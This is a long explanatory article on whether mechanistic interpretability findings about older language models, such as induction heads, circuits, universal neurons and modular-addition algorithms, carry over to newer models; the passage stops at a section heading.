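# Do Findings About the Internals of Older Language Models Hold in Newer Ones?

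## What it means for a finding to hold in another model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it, whereas most testing looks only at inputs and outputs. Researchers have found parts of large language models that do specific jobs, such as units that copy a repeated phrase, internal signals that represent a concept, and a signal that influences whether a chatbot refuses a request. They did most of this work on small or old models. A large share of the worked examples still comes from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Pythia, a set of open models that the research group EleutherAI published in 2023. Whether the findings apply to a model released this year depends partly on what counts as the same finding in two models, and deciding that requires some knowledge of the parts.

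### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in order to predict the next token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, describe the vector at each position as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers call it the residual stream. If x is the stream before a layer, then the stream after it is

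x + Attn(x) + MLP(x + Attn(x))

apart from some rescaling steps. Applied layer after layer, this makes the final vector the original token's vector plus everything that any component has added since. Researchers can talk about one component's contribution because it is one term in a sum.

Attn stands for the layer's attention heads, of which the smallest GPT-2 has twelve per layer and 144 in all. Heads move information between positions. Each head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at every position up to that point. It gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query, and adds a weighted mix of information from them to the stream at the current position. The simplest kind, a previous-token head, puts nearly all its weight on the previous token. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block of neurons that works on each position separately. MLP layers often supply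 stored facts, such as which city a landmark is in.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and researchers usually look for it as a direction in the space of activations (the numbers that the network computes on a given text). If a model has a direction for the colour blue, then the further the activations at a position in the text extend along that direction, the more strongly the model represents blue there. Single neurons are less reliable because many respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a vision network fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into many candidate features, are meant to solve this problem. Barez and colleagues caution that finding a direction that affects refusal does not show that it is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

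A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that carry out an identifiable computation. A standard example is the circuit for indirect-object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the store ..." with "Mary". In GPT-2, researchers traced this task to a group of attention heads, some of which detect that John occurs twice while others copy the remaining name to the end.

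Researchers have two common ways of testing such an explanation. In ablation, they remove a part, for example by setting a head's output to zero, and see whether the model still answers "Mary". In steering, they add something, such as the "blue" direction, to the stream and see whether the model starts to write about blue things. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a successful ablation shows that a part matters but not what it does. Later components also partly make up for a missing head, by an amount that varies from input to input. Hu and colleagues compare this with work on zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but birds with a permanent lesion there recover from the deficit it causes. So if removing a head does great damage in one model and little in another, the heads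 may do different work, or the second model may just compensate better.

### The universality hypothesis

The idea that separately trained networks develop similar internals took shape in computer vision. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks based on AlexNet, an image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. All four scored between 58.65% and 58.84% on the same test images. Li and colleagues then ran identical images through pairs of networks, correlated every unit in one with every unit in the same layer of the other, and used the correlations to match units. Some units had near-perfect matches. For others, even the best match correlated at only about 0.3, which Li and colleagues took to mean that some features are rare and a network does not always learn them. They also found that groups of units could cover the same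 small subspace in different networks even when the individual units differed. For example, one network might use six filters to represent faces while another uses five.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three "speculative claims" on which they hoped to build a field. They claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", which is the universality hypothesis. As evidence for universality, they found curve detectors, units that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle, in four image classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). They also found a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet pictures.

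They called this evidence "anecdotal" and said they did not know whether universal low-level features were the rule or the exception. They were also wary of correlation as a test, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will fire on many of the same pictures even though they are different features. They wanted researchers to characterise a feature properly in several models, then show that the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbours in each.

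Whether universality holds determines what kind of science interpretability can be. Olah and colleagues imagined that if it holds in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in every new model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over and researchers must learn others from scratch.

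Later writers have split the hypothesis in two. Barez and colleagues define weak universality as models using the same algorithms, though they may encode the intermediate results differently. Strong universality means that their representations match. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models. They find less support for the strong version, where the evidence is mostly similarity scores that recent studies have shown to be fragile. If only the weak version is true, even a complete account of one model may fail to generalise to others.

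### Four gaps to cross

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott (2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. "Another model" can differ from the original in any of these, and some differences are larger than others.

- A new random seed. The same design learns from the same data, starting from different random weights. A finding that fails here was a fact about one training run.
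- A larger size. The recipe stays much the same but there are more layers, more heads and a wider residual stream. Some findings do not even fit: a direction in the smallest GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers, and the stream of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096.
- Another architecture or family. Developers differ in their data and in how they split text into tokens, as well as in design. Newer designs also alter the parts described above. In Llama 3, groups of heads share their keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs.
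- Further training, or a new release. Further training starts from the existing weights, so each head keeps its number and a saved direction at least has the right length. A new release may be a product of further training or a network trained from scratch, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

Product names are a poor guide to whether two models differ internally. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, released with different safeguards, so a finding about the weights of one also applies to the other.

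Models also tend to differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to identify why a finding changes between them. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared two code-writing models of similar size, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 58 grammatical constructs in Python and 57 in Rust. For each construct, he looked for neurons that fire whenever it occurs but not when its keyword appears in a comment or a string. The constructs with many such neurons were broadly the same in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust (1 would be an identical ranking). But the signal was clearest around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and at layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam notes that his design cannot show whether data, architecture or starting weights caused the difference, and a comparison of any two off-the-shelf models has the same weakness.

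### Three levels of sameness

In the strictest sense, a finding holds in another model if the same component does the same job in the same place. In a companion essay, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads" in the smallest Pythia model, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4, which attach "quick" and "brown" to "fox". If someone retrained that model from a new seed, there would be no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this job again, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. The heads' outputs are added together, so reordering the heads doesn't change what the layer computes. Li and colleagues had made the same observation about units in vision networks. "Layer 4, head 1 does X" is therefore a claim about one set of weights, whereas "a previous-token head forms early in training" could be true of any transformer. Layer numbers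 are less arbitrary because layers run in order, but layer 4 is proportionally much deeper in a 6-layer model than in a 24-layer one.

In a looser sense, a finding holds in another model if that model uses the same algorithm, even if different components carry it out. Hu and colleagues think much of the stability may be at this level. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes while the heads that carried it out changed. Even the number of heads can vary. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 and five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in seed. All were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate on the John-and-Mary task. They replaced the activations of a few heads with those from a different sentence and checked whether the answer changed to match. Reliably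 switching the answer took at least three heads in GPT-2 and two in each of the others. When they set the threshold for "reliably" at 95%, the number also differed among the five, and in one of them it went from two to three and back during the second half of training.

Some of that variation comes from the 95% threshold, since a pair of heads that succeeds 94.9% of the time fails the test and one that succeeds 95.1% of the time passes. Two models whose circuits differ by one head may still use the same algorithm, but the difference does show that equal accuracy is not evidence of identical circuits.

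In the loosest sense, a finding holds in another model if that model computes the same function, even if it uses a different algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026) give an example in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. To decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, a network can sort them and compare the result with the list 1 to 10, or it can check for duplicates. Sun and Toneva hand-built transformers that use each method, and the two kinds were hard to tell apart from their outputs alone.

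Their test for telling them apart doesn't require anyone to describe the algorithm first. They make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Then they check whether a variant's activations are closer to those of other variants of the same model than to those of the other model's variants. The score is near 1, and the models count as equivalent, if closeness cannot separate the two groups. It is 0 if closeness always can. On the John-and-Mary task, pairs of models within the GPT-2 family averaged 0.73, pairs within the Pythia family averaged 0.92, and pairs across the families averaged 0.13. This fits earlier studies, which had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes.

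Sun and Toneva draw the hopeful conclusion from this that researchers could understand the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia by studying the 160-million-parameter one. For now, this saves less work than it seems to, because making the variants required knowing which components lay outside the circuit, and Sun and Toneva got that information from others' earlier analyses of the models.

Trott's framework instead compares circuits on five "axes of correspondence", borrowed from how neuroscientists compare cells in different brains. Two circuits may match in function, in when they develop during training, in position, in their relations to other components, or in the region of weight space they occupy. Induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, correspond well across models on the first four axes. They do the same job in models of many sizes, form at a similar stage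 of training, sit at similar relative depths and work with a previous-token head. Trott considers only a match in function strictly necessary. Matches on the other axes add confidence, and a mismatch is also informative, particularly if it accompanies a known difference between the models.

### Claims, recipes and objects

A researcher can also reuse three kinds of things from earlier work, which are claims, recipes and objects. A claim is a statement that some structure exists, for example that chat models have a direction that influences refusal. A recipe is the procedure for finding that structure. For the refusal direction, it involves recording the activations on harmful and harmless requests, averaging each set, and subtracting one average from the other. An object is what the recipe produces in one model, such as the vector itself, a dictionary of features, or a label on a particular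 head.

Objects such as steering vectors are the least likely to carry over unchanged. Nothing in a transformer fixes the directions of its residual stream's axes, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the computation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that copies of a model trained from two different seeds learn the same features, but that the features' directions line up only after a rotation. A steering vector copied from one to the other would then point in an arbitrary direction, even though the claim behind it holds in both. The paper predicts that tools defined on activations will carry over better than tools defined on weights, once someone has corrected for the rotation. Its experiments use a two-layer toy model and a 70-million-parameter Pythia, so they provide little evidence about large models. *Transformers converge to invariant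 algorithmic cores* (2026) argues more broadly that explanations meant to generalise should rest on quantities that do not change from one training run to the next. Its example is a single dimension that handles subject–verb agreement in six language models.

Recipes transfer better, but they have two problems. First, they often contain an unstated object, typically a layer number. Someone who had learned from DeepSeek-Coder to look at layer 6 would look in the wrong place in Qwen, and Wilam concludes that any technique tied to a layer needs that layer to be found again in each model. Second, a recipe always produces a result. Subtracting one average from another gives a vector whether or not the model has a refusal direction, so running the procedure on a new model confirms the claim only if ablating the vector or steering with it has the expected effect.

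This matters more as models are replaced faster. Olah and colleagues worried in 2020 about models that changed every year. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*), and by November OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model. Anthropic replaced version 5.1 of Claude Fable and Mythos with 5.2 the same month. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in a comparison that included Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These three are the strongest models open to the public as of early December 2026. He and colleagues tested claims about circuits in models with at most 7.6 billion parameters.

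Trott argues that whether findings hold across models will still matter once software can find circuits automatically. Researchers could then analyse each new model from scratch, but they would need a vocabulary for saying which of the many models they had described are alike, and why. Applying a recipe also requires access to a model's activations, and the developers of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon do not publish the weights. Outsiders studying those models' internals have to rely on what the developers report, or on claims established in other models.

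## Training the same kind of network again

Retraining avoids the problem that released models tend to differ in several ways at once. If researchers train one design twice on the same data and change only the random seed, any difference between the two networks comes from the seed. The drawback is the extra compute, since every comparison needs at least one more training run. The largest Pythia model available in several seeds has 410 million parameters, and the most detailed experiments use far smaller networks that only do addition.

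### Addition on a clock face

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed modulus, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The task suits interpretability because researchers already know algorithms for it and can compare a proposed circuit with them. They can also test the network on every possible pair of numbers, since there are only 3,481 pairs with a modulus of 59, a common choice.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) took apart a one-layer transformer trained on this task and found that it used trigonometry. Such a network starts with no information about the order of the numbers, since each is just an arbitrary token. During training, it arranges them in a circle. With a modulus of 12, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 9 sits at 270° and 5 at 150°. As points (cosine first, then sine), these are (0, −1)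 and (−0.87, 0.5). The network then adds the two angles by means of two identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 and 5, the first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, the position of 2. The network then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and that point. So 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

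A lead of 0.13 is small, and with a modulus of 59 it shrinks to less than 0.01. Networks widen the lead by using several circles at once, each with its own frequency. On a circle of frequency 17, neighbouring numbers are 17 steps apart instead of one. If a network adds the scores from circles of frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the right answer scores 3 and the number next to it scores about 0.69. Nanda and colleagues found networks using between three and eight frequencies.

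### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock and showed that a small design change could produce a different method. They trained two one-layer transformers with a modulus of 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had its attention fixed so that every position always got the same weight. The identities above require the network to multiply its two inputs, and fixing the attention removed its easiest way of doing so.

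The second network used a method called the Pizza. It also puts the numbers on a circle, but it then averages the two points. For 9 and 5 on the 12-hour clock, the average is (−0.43, −0.25), at an angle of 210°. Doubling that gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, so the answer is again 2. The numbers 11 and 3 also sum to 2, and their average lies at 30°, which doubles to 60°. The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the points nearest to that line make up two opposite slices of the pizza.

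Because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, a network can double an angle using only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. Trained networks use a more complicated combination of such terms. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling by listing the MLP's outputs for every input. This didn't explain how the neurons double the angle. The 2024 paper explains the neurons as approximating an integral.

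The Pizza has a weakness, which is that opposite numbers average to the centre of the circle, where there is no angle to double. That happens with 10 + 4 and with 11 + 5, although the answers are 2 and 4. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two methods score a candidate answer c as follows:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

So a Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, should be less confident for some differences between a and b. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. After they cut both networks down to one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

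They then trained many networks with attention set somewhere between constant and ordinary. Networks with little attention mostly learned the Pizza method and those with a lot mostly learned the Clock method, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary came at a higher level of attention. The task never changed, so this is good evidence that the design influenced which method a network learned.

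Most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained were neither. Of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy, only 34% had circular embeddings, and for networks with two to four layers the figure was 6% to 12%. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the others may have narrowly failed it, but the examples include numbers arranged along a line and along a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these for later work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nonetheless calls the circular layout a robust regularity and cites their paper among seven in support. That seems too generous given those percentages.

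### Whether the variants are one algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza, which seem to be a counterexample to universality on a very simple task, are the same algorithm at a higher level of description. They model this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 9 + 5 is 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves both remainders is 2, so 9 + 5 modulo 12 is 2. Each remainder corresponds to a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers such as {2, 5, 8, 11}, and the answer is the number that the cosets share.

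Since 59 is prime, it has no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues proved that a neuron whose input is a wave of one frequency responds instead to an "approximate coset", a run of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one such run, and a few frequencies together leave only one candidate. If this is right, the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, all the designs favoured frequencies that match exact cosets.

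The exception is an MLP with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learns every available frequency. The number of these frequencies is about half the modulus, and adding a layer or a trainable embedding cuts the number learned to a few. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why, and they take this as a sign that the field needs better tools even for a task this simple.

Under their account, the Clock and the Pizza could still be two implementations of one template. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and argued that the Clock does not occur naturally. They trained hundreds of one-layer networks and studied all the neurons that share a frequency as a group. The group's activations formed the same flat disc with ordinary attention and with constant attention. Adding two points on a circle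 produces this shape. They also found the disc in a trained Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. An MLP that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put the torus and the disc in the same class of shape because the disc is a flattened projection of the torus.

This restores universality for the early geometry of these networks, but not for everything about them. In the original experiments, two equally accurate networks still failed on different sums when reduced to a single circle, so someone trying to predict errors would need to know which network they had. The geometric proof also assumes neurons with wave-shaped inputs, so it's less clear what it implies for the networks without circular embeddings.

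A similar dispute exists for other groups. A group is a set of operations that can be chained together, such as the rotations of a square or the reorderings of a list, and modular addition is a simple case. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to chain operations in several groups. They concluded that the networks turn each operation into a matrix and multiply the matrices, which for modular addition amounts to the Clock. Mathematicians can list the basic matrix forms that each group allows, so the possible solutions were known in advance. But the solutions a network learned, and their order, varied arbitrarily between runs. Chughtai and colleagues called this mixed evidence for universality, and the result is close to what Barez and colleagues mean by the weak version.

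In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined networks trained on reorderings of lists and found circuits built on cosets instead of matrix multiplication. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) cites this case as a reminder that experts can disagree about what a network has learned. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will turn up in networks trained on any group. They tested only modular addition themselves and relied on Stander and colleagues for reorderings, so the groups in between remain untested.

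Researchers have disagreed for three years about whether two networks do the same thing, even when the networks have only one layer, the task is known and researchers can retrain the networks as often as they like. They disagree partly about the networks themselves and partly about how detailed a description should be.

### How language models add

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, but the last digit of a written number does, returning to 0 after every 9. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, represent a number *a* as a helix. One part of the representation grows in proportion to *a*. The rest consists of circles, which *a* goes round once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. The choice of 100 rests partly on the assumption that models trained on human text count in tens.

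The paper proposes that the models add by a version of the Clock. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36°. To add 36 and 59, the model would start with 36 at 216° (the same place as 6) and 59 at 324° (the same place as 9). These angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where 5 lies. The circle thus gives the last digit of 95, and the part that grows with the number gives the sum's rough size.

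Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced which features contributed to its answer to the same sum, 36 + 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the total. Another computed the last digit with features that act like entries in an addition table. For example, one feature responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. The same feature was active in text with no explicit sum, such as a journal citation in which the model had to infer a year from a volume number.

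The two accounts fit together fairly well, but one describes circles and the other describes table entries, and neither study tested whether the entries in Claude 3.5 Haiku are made of waves. The idea of looking for periodic structure in numbers carried over from the toy networks, but the details did not. The toy networks' frequencies vary from run to run, while the periods in the open models suit decimal notation. Nobody retrained these larger models, so it's unknown whether a second Llama 3.1 8B trained from a new seed would have the same helix.

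### Five copies of GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared individual neurons in five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, trained with different seeds but otherwise identical. They chose the smallest possible change because if few neurons recur when only the seed differs, even fewer should recur under larger changes.

Their test builds on the one Li and colleagues used for vision networks. They ran 100 million tokens of text through each model and recorded every neuron's activity at every token. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the neuron in each of the other four copies whose activity correlated most closely with its own, then averaged the four correlations.

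The best match among tens of thousands of neurons will look good partly by luck, so Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline. To get it, they randomly mixed the neurons within each layer of the other copies, roughly like rotating the whole space, and searched for the best match again. Mixing keeps almost all the information in a layer but spreads it over different units, so a neuron scores well only if the other copies have a single neuron that matches it, and not just the same information somewhere in the layer. The researchers called a neuron universal if its average best correlation beat the baseline by more than 0.5, and said that no principle dictates this threshold.

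In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) counted as universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but they had too few retrained models of different sizes to tell. Neurons that had a good match in one retrained copy usually had one in all of them, and the matches tended to be at a similar depth.

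The universal neurons were easier to interpret than the rest. Most were inactive most of the time but fired strongly for something specific, such as a particular word, a comma in the previous position, a medical text or a place in Canada. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that fired for that letter and, more weakly, for tokens beginning with it.

Some patterns recurred across copies even though the neurons involved mostly did not match one to one. From about halfway through the network, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years, became increasingly common. In the last layers, neurons that lower the probability of such a set outnumbered them. All five copies of GPT-2 medium had this pattern, and five Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters had much the same one.

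Features need not line up with single neurons, so the copies may have learned the same features even though only a low percentage of their neurons are universal. Sparse autoencoders can find features that are spread across several neurons, but the features they find also depend on the random seed.

### Circuits across sizes and over training

Attention heads may be a better unit to study than neurons, since there are far fewer of them and several have well-understood functions. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. EleutherAI had trained all sizes on the same data and saved 154 snapshots of each model over 300 billion tokens of training. Researchers can therefore vary size while holding most other things fixed, but with only one run per size they cannot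 separate the effect of size from that of the random seed.

They studied four simple tasks: the John-and-Mary task, choosing "he" or "she" to fit a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. At each snapshot, an automatic method scored every connection between components by how much worse the answer would be if the connection carried activations from a different sentence. They treated the smallest set of top-scoring connections that preserved 80% of the model's performance as the circuit.

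Individual attention heads did not always keep the same function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began copying the correct name to the end of the sentence after about 4 billion tokens, then abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which responds to "11" by promoting "12", lost this behaviour late in training, just as a head six layers later was gaining it. Performance on the tasks stayed level throughout.

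Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They first worked out the John-and-Mary circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M. The circuit has three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to steer attention away from it, and the last group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. They then measured how much of the relevant effect passed through each step at earlier snapshots and in the larger models. The scores for the last step stayed above 70% and the others were generally above 50%, with no sudden shifts once the circuit had formed.

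The circuit in Pythia-160M, however, lacked one type of head that the larger models used. Heads that suppress repeated words helped the Pythia models reach the right answer, but worked against it in the original GPT-2 analysis. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. An explanation from a small model may therefore correctly describe a larger model's method but omit many of the components that carry it out.

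These tasks are easy enough for a model with 160 million parameters, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. They also studied only one family of models.

### When heads form and where

Trott separated the effects of random seed and model size by studying Pythia models of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), each trained with nine seeds. To find previous-token heads, he gave each model ten English stories at 16 points during training and measured the share of each head's attention that went to the token just before the current one.

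Strong previous-token heads appeared at nearly the same time in models of all four sizes, at around training step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variance. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more sharply, and their best heads attended more exclusively to the previous token.

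The location of these heads was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, previous-token attention had only a loose tendency to peak in the middle layers. Trott measured only attention patterns and did not ablate any heads, so his results show when and where heads start to attend to the previous token, but not what the models use them for.

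The timing is not always this regular. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), ten seeds of a 12,000-parameter network all learned addition modulo 10, but their accuracy jumped after anywhere from about 320 to 760 passes through the data. The study also found that changing the order in which the computer summed numbers, or the device it ran on, could alter whether an individual seed learned the task, though the average success rate did not detectably change.

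One reason for the agreement among the Pythia models is that they share more than an architecture. They all process 2.1 million tokens per training step. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, showed how much this matters for induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch and varied the batch size B (how many stretches of text the model sees per step) and the context size C (how many tokens each stretch contains). The number of tokens that a model sees before induction heads begin to form was close to

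N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

This comes to about 46 million tokens with 16 stretches of 1,024 tokens, and about 820 million with Pythia's settings of 1,024 stretches of 2,048 tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding model size did not significantly improve the formula. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the settings with two more seeds, the results barely changed.

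So the finding that induction heads form at around 2 billion tokens partly reflects how EleutherAI and others set up their training runs. The formula applies better to other setups. It could still fail for today's largest models, because the largest model Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves had 350 million parameters, and they used existing models for larger sizes.

They also changed the training text. Models that saw no more than 16 tokens at a time never formed induction heads. When they selected text with more or fewer repeated word pairs, the heads became stronger or weaker but did not form noticeably earlier or later. In a further experiment with 60 models, they generated text and controlled how often a token came up again and how reliably the same token followed it the second time. Induction heads did not form below a certain combination of the two, and reliability mattered more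 than twice as much as frequency.

Only retraining can show that repetition in the training text is a reason models have induction heads. A survey of finished models could show only that they all have them. Knowing the reason also helps predict what unexamined models contain. A new model trained on ordinary text with a long context easily meets the conditions for forming induction heads, so one would expect it to have them regardless of who built it.

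### Single runs at a billion parameters

For models with more than a few hundred million parameters, researchers mostly have to use training runs that developers have already paid for. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) compared saved snapshots of three models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the right earlier token at least 50 times as much attention as others.

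All three models had at least three induction heads early in training, by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion of an eventual 5 trillion in OLMoE. OLMoE's first public snapshot is from that point, so its heads may have formed earlier. But only about a third of the heads that belonged to either the first or the final induction circuit belonged to both. These circuits have just a few heads, so a single head joining or leaving changes that figure a lot. In OLMo, the overlap was low because heads joined the circuit, not because any dropped out. In OLMoE, though, the two strongest early heads lost the induction pattern almost completely, with one falling from 165 times the baseline to 3 times.

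Xu then ablated the heads that had stopped acting as induction heads. In Pythia, they had become attention sinks, which direct nearly all their attention to the first token and contribute little, and removing them from the finished model made no real difference to its induction. In OLMoE, one former induction head had switched to finding earlier occurrences of the current token, a step in induction, so a search for induction heads by their attention pattern would have missed it. Removing this head still lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, a large drop given that the model got only 4% to 5% of these artificial test items right before the removal.

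This agrees with what Tigges and colleagues saw in smaller models, where the function remained after the heads that had performed it stopped doing so. A list of head numbers from an old analysis can therefore go out of date during a single training run, even before a developer releases a new version.

Xu's three models differ in several respects and each comes from one seed, so he cannot say which heads would not reappear in a second run, or whether the mixture-of-experts design is related to the head that changed function. He notes that retraining a model of this size on natural text is expensive. For models that cost hundreds of times more, researchers outside the companies that build them can only compare the finished models.

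## The same attention heads and circuits in different model families

Induction heads are a good place to start comparing finished models because researchers know in detail how they work and can find them with a simple automatic test. Researchers have also looked for these heads in several model designs that became common only after the original research.

### How an induction head works

Given the text "Ada Lovelace met Ada", with each word as one token, a model with induction heads will raise the probability that the next word is "Lovelace", because "Lovelace" followed "Ada" earlier. This takes two attention heads in different layers.

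First, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds information about that earlier token to the residual stream. The stream at "Lovelace" then represents both "Lovelace" and the token before it, "Ada".

The induction head sits in a later layer. If xᵢ is the stream at position i, two formulas describe any attention head:

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d

output(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) W_O W_V xⱼ

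The score determines how strongly the head attends from position i to position j. The number d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the weights a(i, j) are the scores rescaled to be positive and add up to 1.

Researchers call the matching step the QK circuit, after the query and key matrices in the first formula. In an induction head, W_Q reads the current token, and W_K reads the token before it, which the previous-token head has recorded at that position. The query at the second "Ada" therefore matches the key at "Lovelace", because both represent "Ada". The copying step is called the OV circuit, after the output and value matrices in the second formula. W_V reads "Lovelace" at the matched position, and W_O writes it into the stream at the second "Ada" in a form that makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next.

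One head can't do this alone because the score depends only on xᵢ and xⱼ, and before any attention, xⱼ contains nothing about the token before position j. Ordinary models with a single layer therefore do not form induction heads.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occur together in normal text. Researchers can therefore test for induction heads by giving a model a sequence of random tokens that repeats once within the same prompt. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it.

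### The original evidence

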